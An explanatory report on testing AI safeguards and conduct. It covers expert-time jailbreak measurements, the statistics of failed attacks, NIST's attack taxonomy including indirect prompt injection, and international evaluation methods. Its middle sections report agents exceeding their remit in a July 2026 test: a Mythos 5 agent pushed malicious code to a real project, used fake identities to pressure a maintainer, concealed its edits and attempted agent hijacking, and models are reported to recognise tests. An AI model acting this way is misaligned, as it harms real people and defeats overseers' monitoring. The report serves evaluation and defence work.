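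Open-weight models are also harder to protect, because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies that are already on other people's computers. AISI broke the safeguards on open-weight models much faster than those on well-defended closed models, but some closed models from less careful companies did no better. There is early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills, but AISI is unsure how well this works in practice.

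More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks when AISI compared the two, and nothing in the data came close to a 40-fold improvement. AISI used attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan AI, a security company, and compared how well models resisted them with the same models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). AISI adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer hasn't improved the classifiers around it.

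The result is limited because the competition measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many hours experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, and Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed measure of ability. It is still good evidence that safeguards won't become strong just because models improve. But we can learn little from it about how much a model's ability might strengthen its safeguards once a company has also invested in defences.

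### Results from 2026

The clearest later result is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI, AISI tested the model's protections against cyber misuse and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model worked as an agent over several turns. This account is more believable because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing it.

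OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration error. OpenAI's other testing campaigns had also found serious cyber jailbreaks, and the company says the final version blocked all those it had verified. It reports a similar result for biology, where expert attackers sometimes got past the model's own refusals but a classifier identified the serious jailbreaks. These are useful checks on known attacks, but they don't measure how long AISI's experts would have needed to find a new one.

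The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours of the previous year don't show that progress had stopped, because the six were for cyber misuse and the seven were for biological misuse, usually the best-defended subject. If cyber requests were among the ones that had taken Davies's team about 10 minutes on an earlier model, six hours would be a large improvement. Davies doesn't say in his talk whether they were.

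The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This suggests that no company had yet built safeguards that AISI couldn't get past, though it is a looser claim than saying AISI had found a universal jailbreak for each model. The article also describes four AISI experts persuading a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax after it had first refused. It doesn't mention any check on whether the instructions would have worked.

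Later in the year OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, or by nearly a factor of five. This is probably a real gain in the model's own refusals. But a fixed collection contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, and a refusal rate cannot be converted into the hours an expert would need to find a new one.

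### How good a measure is expert time?

AISI has broken every system it has tested, so safeguards can be compared only by how much effort they took to break. Expert time is a simple measure of that effort, and a safety case needs a number like this. But Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

The 40-fold figure comes from two systems in one field of misuse, with a single time for each, so luck could account for some of the gap. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break and the time to a jailbreak followed an exponential distribution, the usual model when success is equally likely in every minute. One time would then be at least 42 times the other in 2/(1 + 42) of such comparisons, or about 5 per cent. The assumption is crude, and the later system does seem to have been better defended, because the public weakness that broke the earlier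 one wasn't enough to break it. But the true ratio could easily be 10 or 100.

It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects progress over time, because AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether one company made both. If two companies did, part of the gap may reflect differences between them. Davies's rough figures show a 10-fold difference between companies' models at the same moment. A UK government press release nonetheless described the result as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". It did mention that protection varies across companies, but its wording suggests a general trend, which two measurements can't establish.

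The time experts need to break a model's safeguards also depends on their skill. Davies says that each time the defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks. If a new model takes six hours to break, as an older one did, its safeguards may still be much stronger, because the attackers may have improved too. Testers could check this by keeping some older systems and attacking them again with current methods. If the older model now took one hour instead of six, the difference would show how much the attackers had improved.

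Counting human hours also leaves out the work that machines do, as in AISI's automated technique of February 2026 and the companies' own searches. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks for its GPT-5.6 models. Some attackers could easily afford an attack that takes an expert one hour to set up and a computer a month to run, while others could not, so testers ought to report the computing cost alongside the human hours.

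Only the first attacker has to do the full work of finding a universal jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, others can copy it in minutes. In AISI's own comparison, its expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public. The seven hours for the later system are an estimate of how long it takes to discover a jailbreak. If the discoverer shared it and the company was slow to respond, others could break the system with almost no effort within a day.

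AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Its finding that jailbroken answers are about as accurate as those of an unprotected model only partly addresses this, since an unprotected model can be wrong too. Safeguard results therefore need to be read together with capability results. Safeguards that can be broken in ten minutes are of little concern if the model has no dangerous capabilities, but even seven hours of protection may be far too little if the model can guide a beginner through a virology experiment.

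The meaning of "universal" also varies. Clymer and colleagues use it for a method that turns any question into one that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. In the GPT-5.5 test, it meant success on all the cyber requests OpenAI had provided. A different set might have been easier or harder, so an outsider can't properly judge the six hours without knowing how well the set represents what real attackers would ask.

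The curves in the safety case would address several of these problems. They show partial success, such as when a red-teamer gets a third of the answers in the first hour and the rest only after a week. Separate curves for each red-teamer also show how much the results depend on individual skill. AISI's published comparison gives only one point for each system. Publishing full curves, with the number of testers and their access, would tell readers much more about the safeguards without revealing how the attacks work.

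### What a failed attack proves

AISI has so far always got in, but a developer may one day report that nobody could break its safeguards. Statistics can say what such a report would be worth under ideal conditions. Suppose that testers draw 300 attacks independently and at random from some fixed population of attacks, and that all 300 fail. If a share *p* of the population would succeed, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

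*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

If *n* attacks all fail, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3/*n* of attacks of this kind would work. Here that is 3/300, or 1 in 100.

This gives only limited assurance. If the true share were 1 per cent, an attacker who made another 300 random attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a success.

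Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. If the bookshop owner checks 300 randomly chosen ordinary conversations and finds no spoilers, she can be fairly confident that the assistant gives away the ending in no more than about 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. But she can infer almost nothing from that sample about how the assistant would handle a customer determined to find out who the murderer is, because that customer learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt.

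AISI's seven-hour attack shows how misleading the bound can be. Suppose the expert made an attempt every two minutes, or 210 in total, and only the last one worked. After 209 failures, the formula would have put the success rate below about 1.4 per cent, yet the next attempt would have produced a jailbreak that worked on most requests. The bound would have been falsely reassuring because it treats the failures as a random sample, when they were part of the expert's search for a jailbreak.

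Attempts can also fail for the same reason. If 300 attacks are small variations on one idea that the developer has blocked, they are closer to one failure than to 300. Large automated tests are especially prone to this, because a program can easily produce thousands of variations.

Counting hours instead of attempts doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a red team finds no jailbreak in 40 hours and its chance of success is the same in every hour. The average time to a jailbreak could still be as short as 13 hours, since a team with that average would find none in about 5 per cent of 40-hour tests. A team that learns as it goes probably has a better chance in its fortieth hour than in its first, in which case 40 hours of failure would be even weaker evidence that the next hour would fail too.

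A failed attack can also support a different argument, about skill. If experts with generous pay, good information and plenty of time can't break the safeguards, a lone novice with fewer advantages probably can't either. Clymer and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they require the red team to be more competent, on average, than the novices it stands in for. The argument is sensible for any one novice, but it becomes weaker after release, when far more people can try, including some who are more skilled than the red team and who may share what they find. Their hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working for as long as the assistant is on the market, and has it search the internet for jailbreaks that others have found.

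## Conduct tests: what agents do that nobody asked for

Conduct tests check whether an agent keeps to the limits of its job when breaking them would help it finish. Unlike capability and safeguard tests, which assume a malicious user, they involve none.

Conduct is harder to test than ability. If a model completes an attack once, testers know it can do it. To test conduct, they have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which AISI called "a significantly harder scientific problem" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. Testers may also fail to think of the opportunities for misbehaviour that matter.

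Early results were fairly reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two models often refused some of the work. The most important evidence since then came by accident from a capability test.

### The incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

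In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. According to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), each agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported no unsanctioned actions in the remaining five models' 44 runs.

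Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's attempt at a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target relies on. The agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people and attempted agent hijacking, which means turning someone else's agent against its user by planting instructions in material that agent reads.

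GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It opened accounts with outside services and put attack code meant for the simulated network on a server reachable from the public internet. OpenAI says that this didn't work and that there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted the server.

The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

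The activity had gone on for up to three days before AISI noticed it. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity and found the malicious submission. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

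Staff then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. It has since shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Nine in 43 runs is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 per cent if the runs were independent. They were not, so the count is a poor guide to how often an agent would start such activity by itself. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and materials. GPT-5.6 Sol's one unsanctioned run also used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public.

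### What caused it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents did these things to complete the task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI hadn't told the agents what they could do on the open internet, and it hadn't forbidden them to deceive people. It had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. AISI also conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as they improved.

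In August AISI couldn't say how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues followed this up for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software around the agent periodically replaces that text with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let some copies of the model continue the task and asked others whether the attack would be in scope and whether it would cause harm.

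After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the copies that continued the task attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit ban cut the attack rate from 100 per cent to 12 per cent, so a clear rule in July might have prevented much of the trouble, though nobody could have relied on it. The experiment doesn't show what a ban would do without the 16 additions, or in the original prompt, where such rules normally go. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* emphasises that warnings did nothing to reduce the attacks, but that is true only of the information about the maintainer.

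Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it leaned towards whatever conclusion would let it carry on with the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that showed only that the project used AI coding tools. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

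The difference between models is good evidence, but the one-sidedness is weaker evidence because the maintainer really was a person. A model arguing for the true conclusion has plenty of valid arguments, and a researcher may be slower to notice a bad one. The researchers also concede that they relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify, and that they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed for a firmer explanation.

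Other models behaved as Mythos 5 did. In the replays, every model except Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in conditions where it said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

### Simulated attacks

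AISI then set out to measure how often agents would do this in other settings, without putting anyone at risk. The first published result, in September 2026, was that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Even when the task's scope was explicit, Astra went outside it in a minority of cases, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models across 100 scenarios, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. Each scenario gives the agent a cybersecurity challenge, a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulates the responses to the agent's commands. The researchers record how far the agent goes, from investigating a third party to trying to deliver malicious code.

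| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
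| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but Opus 5.5's stated reason for stopping was mostly scope or harm, while GPT-5.5's was mostly practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have carried out the attack. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model often ran out of room for text before the end.

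OpenAI, however, found in its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on average and still get worse in one situation. But the situation AISI simulated is an important one, and Astra attacked in it more than four times as often as its predecessor.

### From a simulated rate to deployment

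Astra's rate of 32 per cent applies to an agent that is already trying to hack something, has failed repeatedly and can reach an outsider. It isn't the share of users who will see Astra attack someone. Suppose that users give a model *N* long tasks, that a share *q* of these put it in such a position, and that it then attacks with probability *p*. The expected number of attacks is *Nqp*, and AISI's simulation estimates only *p*. If *N* is a million, *p* is 0.32 and *q* is one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the expected number is 32.

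Even *p* would probably be different in ordinary use, where classifiers are on and the developer may be monitoring. AISI stressed that its test conditions didn't match the way companies make their models available to the public. But the difference matters less for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies the model to invited partners without the safety classifiers built into its generally available sibling, Fable 5.

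The simulation could also overestimate *p* if a model attacks because it has recognised that its environment is simulated. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fake, so Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays of the incident. The other seven models' reasoning more often described the internet services they used as real than as simulated, so their rates are easier to interpret.

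AISI advises evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has stated that it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 described its target as simulated when the target was a real person. A model that wrongly concludes its target is simulated can harm a real person, and that conclusion can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a separate Mythos 5 incident for this reason, although it says its systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test.

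The opposite error arises when a model suspects that its conduct is being tested and behaves well because of it. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

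Counting only the runs in which a model never mentions a test may not fully solve this problem. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45 per cent of cases. Either the question gave it the idea, or its written reasoning had left out much of what it could infer. More realistic test environments would help, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, an agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

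### A flaw in the models or in the test?

AISI and others have explained the July incident in two ways. The first puts most of the blame on the test, which encouraged agents to mistake everything they could reach for part of a hacking exercise. AISI told agents to hack, gave them internet access without rules for using it, and turned off filters that might have intervened. In some runs, it also gave them a task that looked impossible within the rules. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". OpenAI attributes the incident to both the test configurations and the models' growing capabilities.

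The other explanation is that the test exposed a defect in the models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express in August that the models "took deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take". The word "deliberate" was stronger than AISI's evidence justified at the time. The agent certainly set out to mislead the maintainer, but it may have thought this was a move in a game. Its attempt to hide what it had done doesn't rule this out, since an agent playing against an imaginary maintainer would have the same reason to hide it.

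Comparisons between models are more informative. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. If the situation alone had caused the attack, the other models should have attacked about as often. Järviniemi and colleagues' replays also count against the test-design explanation, because correcting the model's information about the maintainer didn't stop the attack.

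The defect in the model better explains why Mythos 5 attacked. The test design explains why the attack reached real people, and it would have been a serious failing even if every model had behaved well. Similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing contractor Irregular in 2026, some of them caused by accidental internet connections, suggest that neither problem was unique to AISI. The dispute matters less for the security of future tests, because a tester who can't yet train the defect out of a model has to assume it is there.

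### Securing the tests

AISI adopted that assumption in August 2026. It wrote that it should design its evaluations expecting a capable model to try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance what the model could then do. It promised to give its cyber ranges the detailed network controls it already had in all its other evaluations, and to make staff justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It also promised monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

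AISI began searching past transcripts for incidents it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 of them, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews reported on the case. Such a search depends on good records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts for AI testing should cover the evaluator's infrastructure as well as the list of permitted targets, so that a client who learns of a faulty set-up months later can find out whether it affected their tests.

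OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers, including how they agree on scope, when testers may allow internet access or lower safeguards, and when they should stop a test. It later said it would give testers recommended security controls for high-risk work.

On 1 October AISI published an update on what it had changed and what remained to be done. By the follow-up report later that month, it had strengthened its test systems and introduced monitoring during evaluations. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on ways to contain incidents caused by agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

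Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* goes further, reporting that AISI decided to run its future evaluations without internet access. Testing offline could understate capabilities, since real attackers can go online. The detailed network controls that AISI promised in August could reduce this problem by letting an agent download tools but not open accounts or write to strangers.

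## NIST's vocabulary and guidance, and comparing tests between countries

AISI and OpenAI reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra's conduct, and readers have to study how each organisation set up its tests to see why. This would be easier if testers used the same terms for the same attacks, followed similar methods and published enough for others to check their results. Standards bodies such as NIST try to get testers to do this.

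Suppose two bookshops each announce that their assistant resists 95 per cent of attacks. One may have counted attempts by customers who simply asked for a book's ending, while the other may have hired specialists who had seen the assistant's hidden instructions. A buyer can't tell which assistant is better protected unless the shops also report who the attackers were, what they knew and what counted as a success.

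### Naming the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's vocabulary for attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The current edition, AI 100-2, dates from March 2025, and Xander Davies of AISI is one of its six authors. Its guidance is voluntary.

The taxonomy first separates predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts (a spam filter, for instance), from generative AI, which produces text or images. It then separates attacks that tamper with a system during training from those made after it is deployed.

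Attackers also have different goals. They may want to stop a system from working for other people (an availability breakdown), make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation) or extract private information (a privacy compromise). Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker gets round the developer's restrictions on what the model can be used for.

Access means what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the source code or the model's parameters. Someone with only query access can send inputs and read the replies. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. The attacker knows everything in a white-box attack, little or nothing in a black-box attack, and something in between in a grey-box attack. White-box tests show how a system would hold up against the worst possible attacker, while black-box tests are closer to what an ordinary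 user could do.

One example is the customer who gets the bookshop's assistant to name the murderer. The system is generative, the attack comes after training, and the goal is misuse. The customer has only query access and knows nothing about how the shop built the assistant, so this is a black-box attack. It falls under prompt injection (NISTAML.018) in NIST's index.

Now suppose a rival shop hides an instruction in a book's description, and the assistant reads it and starts recommending the rival. This is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), which attackers also use to hijack agents. The attacker's goal is an integrity violation, because the assistant now gives customers bad advice. Training the assistant to refuse requests for spoilers wouldn't help, since the customer's question is innocent.

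Attacks with the same name can have different goals. Prompt injection appears in the index under all four goals, so a claim that a model "resists prompt injection" could mean several things. The attacker's knowledge also matters, especially when comparing how many hours experts needed. If two equally skilled teams each needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in different models, but only the first team had a full description of the safeguards, the second team's model probably has weaker safeguards.

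The taxonomy is much less useful for conduct tests, because Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and leave out failures that involve no attacker. They also don't recommend how much risk to accept, because they think this depends too much on how the system is used.

NIST is also cautious about defences. Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them, which is another reason why a failed attack proves little about a model's security.

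### What NIST asks of a red team

NIST has published its other guidance on testing in several documents, all of them voluntary.

| Document | Subject | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-1, the AI Risk Management Framework | Managing the risks of AI in an organisation | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
| AI 600-1, the generative AI profile | Applying the framework to generative AI | Published July 2024 |
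| AI 800-1 | Managing the misuse of powerful models | NIST released a first draft on 26 July 2024 and a second in January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests | First draft, open for comments until 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published February 2026 |

The framework divides an organisation's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and red-teaming belongs mainly to measuring. The more specific generative AI profile lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, invented facts and breaches of privacy, and suggests actions to address them. It recommends that red team members have varied backgrounds and know the relevant field, and that organisations analyse the results further before acting on them.

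President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed this revision among the agency's tasks under the plan.

AI 800-1 is the closest of these documents to AISI's five steps for safeguards. It recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and how, measure that risk before release, and use red teams to test whether an attacker could get past the safeguards.

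CAISI wrote the draft AI 800-2 and asked for comments on it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers tests that a computer runs and marks, so little of it is directly about human red teams, but some of its advice still applies to them, such as deciding in advance what a test should measure. The International Network was still citing the first draft in July 2026, which suggests that NIST hadn't yet replaced it.

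### The public exercise of 2024

NIST has also tried red-teaming with members of the public. In May 2024 it launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that tests AI applications in three ways. NIST tests the model, red-teamers attack the application, and other people use it as they normally would. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes the red-teamers' job as identifying possible harmful outcomes, finding out how they could occur and stress-testing the safeguards.

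Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. One of the pilot's three scenarios closely resembled the bookshop, since red-teamers tried to get a film and television assistant to reveal spoilers. In the other two, they tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner and false information from a travel adviser.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the public part of the pilot, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers wanted outsiders because a developer's own red team tends to look for harms the developer has already listed. They also thought official lists of risks were often too general to apply to a particular product.

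A second exercise tested NIST's list of risk categories. Humane Intelligence chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online round and brought them to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, on 24 to 26 October 2024. Working in two teams, they attacked office software from four companies, tried to produce failures in six of the categories, and then judged how useful the categories had been. This was a sensible way to test NIST's profile, because a category is of little use in a report if red-teamers can't apply it to a real failure.

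The results are harder to establish. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of reporting by WIRED, participants found 139 new ways past the safeguards of systems including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar software. They reportedly found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. The article claims officials never published the finished report because they wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

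The organisers' account confirms the event and its purpose but doesn't say how many attacks succeeded. Kennedy and colleagues call their government partner only "undisclosed", whereas The Decoder identifies it as NIST. That is very plausible, because the exercise tested NIST's own document and the organisers thank their colleagues at NIST. The figure of 139 depends on the press account, and it can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody has reported how many attempts the teams made.

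The report probably went unpublished, since the organisers were still concealing their partner's name a year later. The motive is much less certain, because WIRED's sources were anonymous and both NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so the change of government can't be the whole explanation.

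NIST also did not suppress all its work of this kind. It published the report on the ARIA pilot on 13 November 2025, well into Trump's term. NIST (2025) concluded that model tests, red-teaming and ordinary use could together give evidence about an application's wider effects. In September 2026, it published a manual for planning similar evaluations. But without the CAMLIS report, outsiders can't see which risk categories caused problems or whether NIST has good reasons to keep those categories.

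### A platform with hidden questions

NIST's newest testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, is meant to compare models on the same questions while keeping those questions secret. NIST (2026) published the plan on 24 July 2026. Organisations with useful data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests on its own closed system, so developers can't train their models on the questions beforehand.

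NIST will publish a leaderboard that lists each model by name, with its score and the uncertainty in that score. It hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually, but it started with three tests and results from one model. NIST describes all three tests as image analysis in its announcement. None of this is red-teaming, but the platform could help red teams later if NIST added secret sets of attacks. Outsiders would then have to trust NIST that the sets were fair.

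### Why two institutes can disagree about the same model

Two national institutes could test the same model on chemistry and report different scores, such as 70 and 58 per cent, without either having made a mistake.

Evaluators in different countries may report different results for the same model because they measured different things. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. The two can differ, as ExecutiveGov notes, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

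Suppose a model always gets the same 70 questions right on a 100-question test. Its accuracy on this test is exactly 70 per cent, and repeating the test adds no information. But if the questions are a random sample of chemistry questions, the estimate of its accuracy in chemistry has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 61 to 79 per cent. If two institutes each tested the model on their own random sample of 100 questions, their scores would differ by at least 10 points roughly one time in seven.

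NIST recommends a statistical model that can account for differences between questions and often measures the uncertainty in test results more precisely. It demonstrated the method using results from 22 frontier AI models and three public benchmarks.

Many other differences come from how the institutes run the test. The International Network (NAAIMES) dealt with these in its first guidance, completed in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on, how much reasoning they let the model do and which company was running it. The company matters because a provider may compress a model's parameters to save money, or limit how much text it can handle, and either choice can change the model's ability.

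The scoring rule can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and testers give it five independent attempts. An institute that reports the average success rate will publish 40 per cent. If it counts a task as solved after a single success, it will publish 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 per cent. If it requires at least three successes, the figure is about 32 per cent. All three figures are correct, but the 92 per cent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 32 per cent figure to a customer who needs reliable work.

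According to NAAIMES, the institutes should always mark answers in the same way but have more freedom in how they obtain them. Identical settings don't always give the fairest comparison of abilities, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. An institute looking for each model's best performance may therefore need different prompts.

Testers who use this freedom to keep adjusting a prompt until the score rises may be fitting it to those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends that evaluators explore with 2 to 5 questions, adjust their settings on about 70 to 80 per cent of the rest, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result. It calls mixing these sets of questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

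The guidance has a large gap for red-teaming because it excludes safeguard tests, agent tests, conduct tests and uplift studies. It mostly covers automated capability tests that somebody else has already designed, which NAAIMES chose because new evaluators will probably run them first. That is a reasonable place to begin, but it means the Network hasn't yet agreed on a procedure for measuring how hard a model's safeguards are to break.

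### The joint exercise on agents

The Network has made more progress on agents through joint testing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. The United States is a member of the Network but isn't among the listed participants. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models, and the report identifies the models in the first strand only by letters.

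Singapore led that strand, which dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 158 tasks, half on each subject, and covered nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. AISI led the other strand, on cybersecurity, which included separate analyses of changes to the prompt and of bugs in the test machines.

In some of Singapore's tasks, the user openly asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the danger was less obvious. For example, a user might ask the agent to publish messages without noticing that one contained a password.

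Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools that couldn't affect anyone outside the test. The organisers wrote the tools' responses by hand, because a language model simulating them might have responded differently each time. This made results easier to compare across languages but the tests less realistic.

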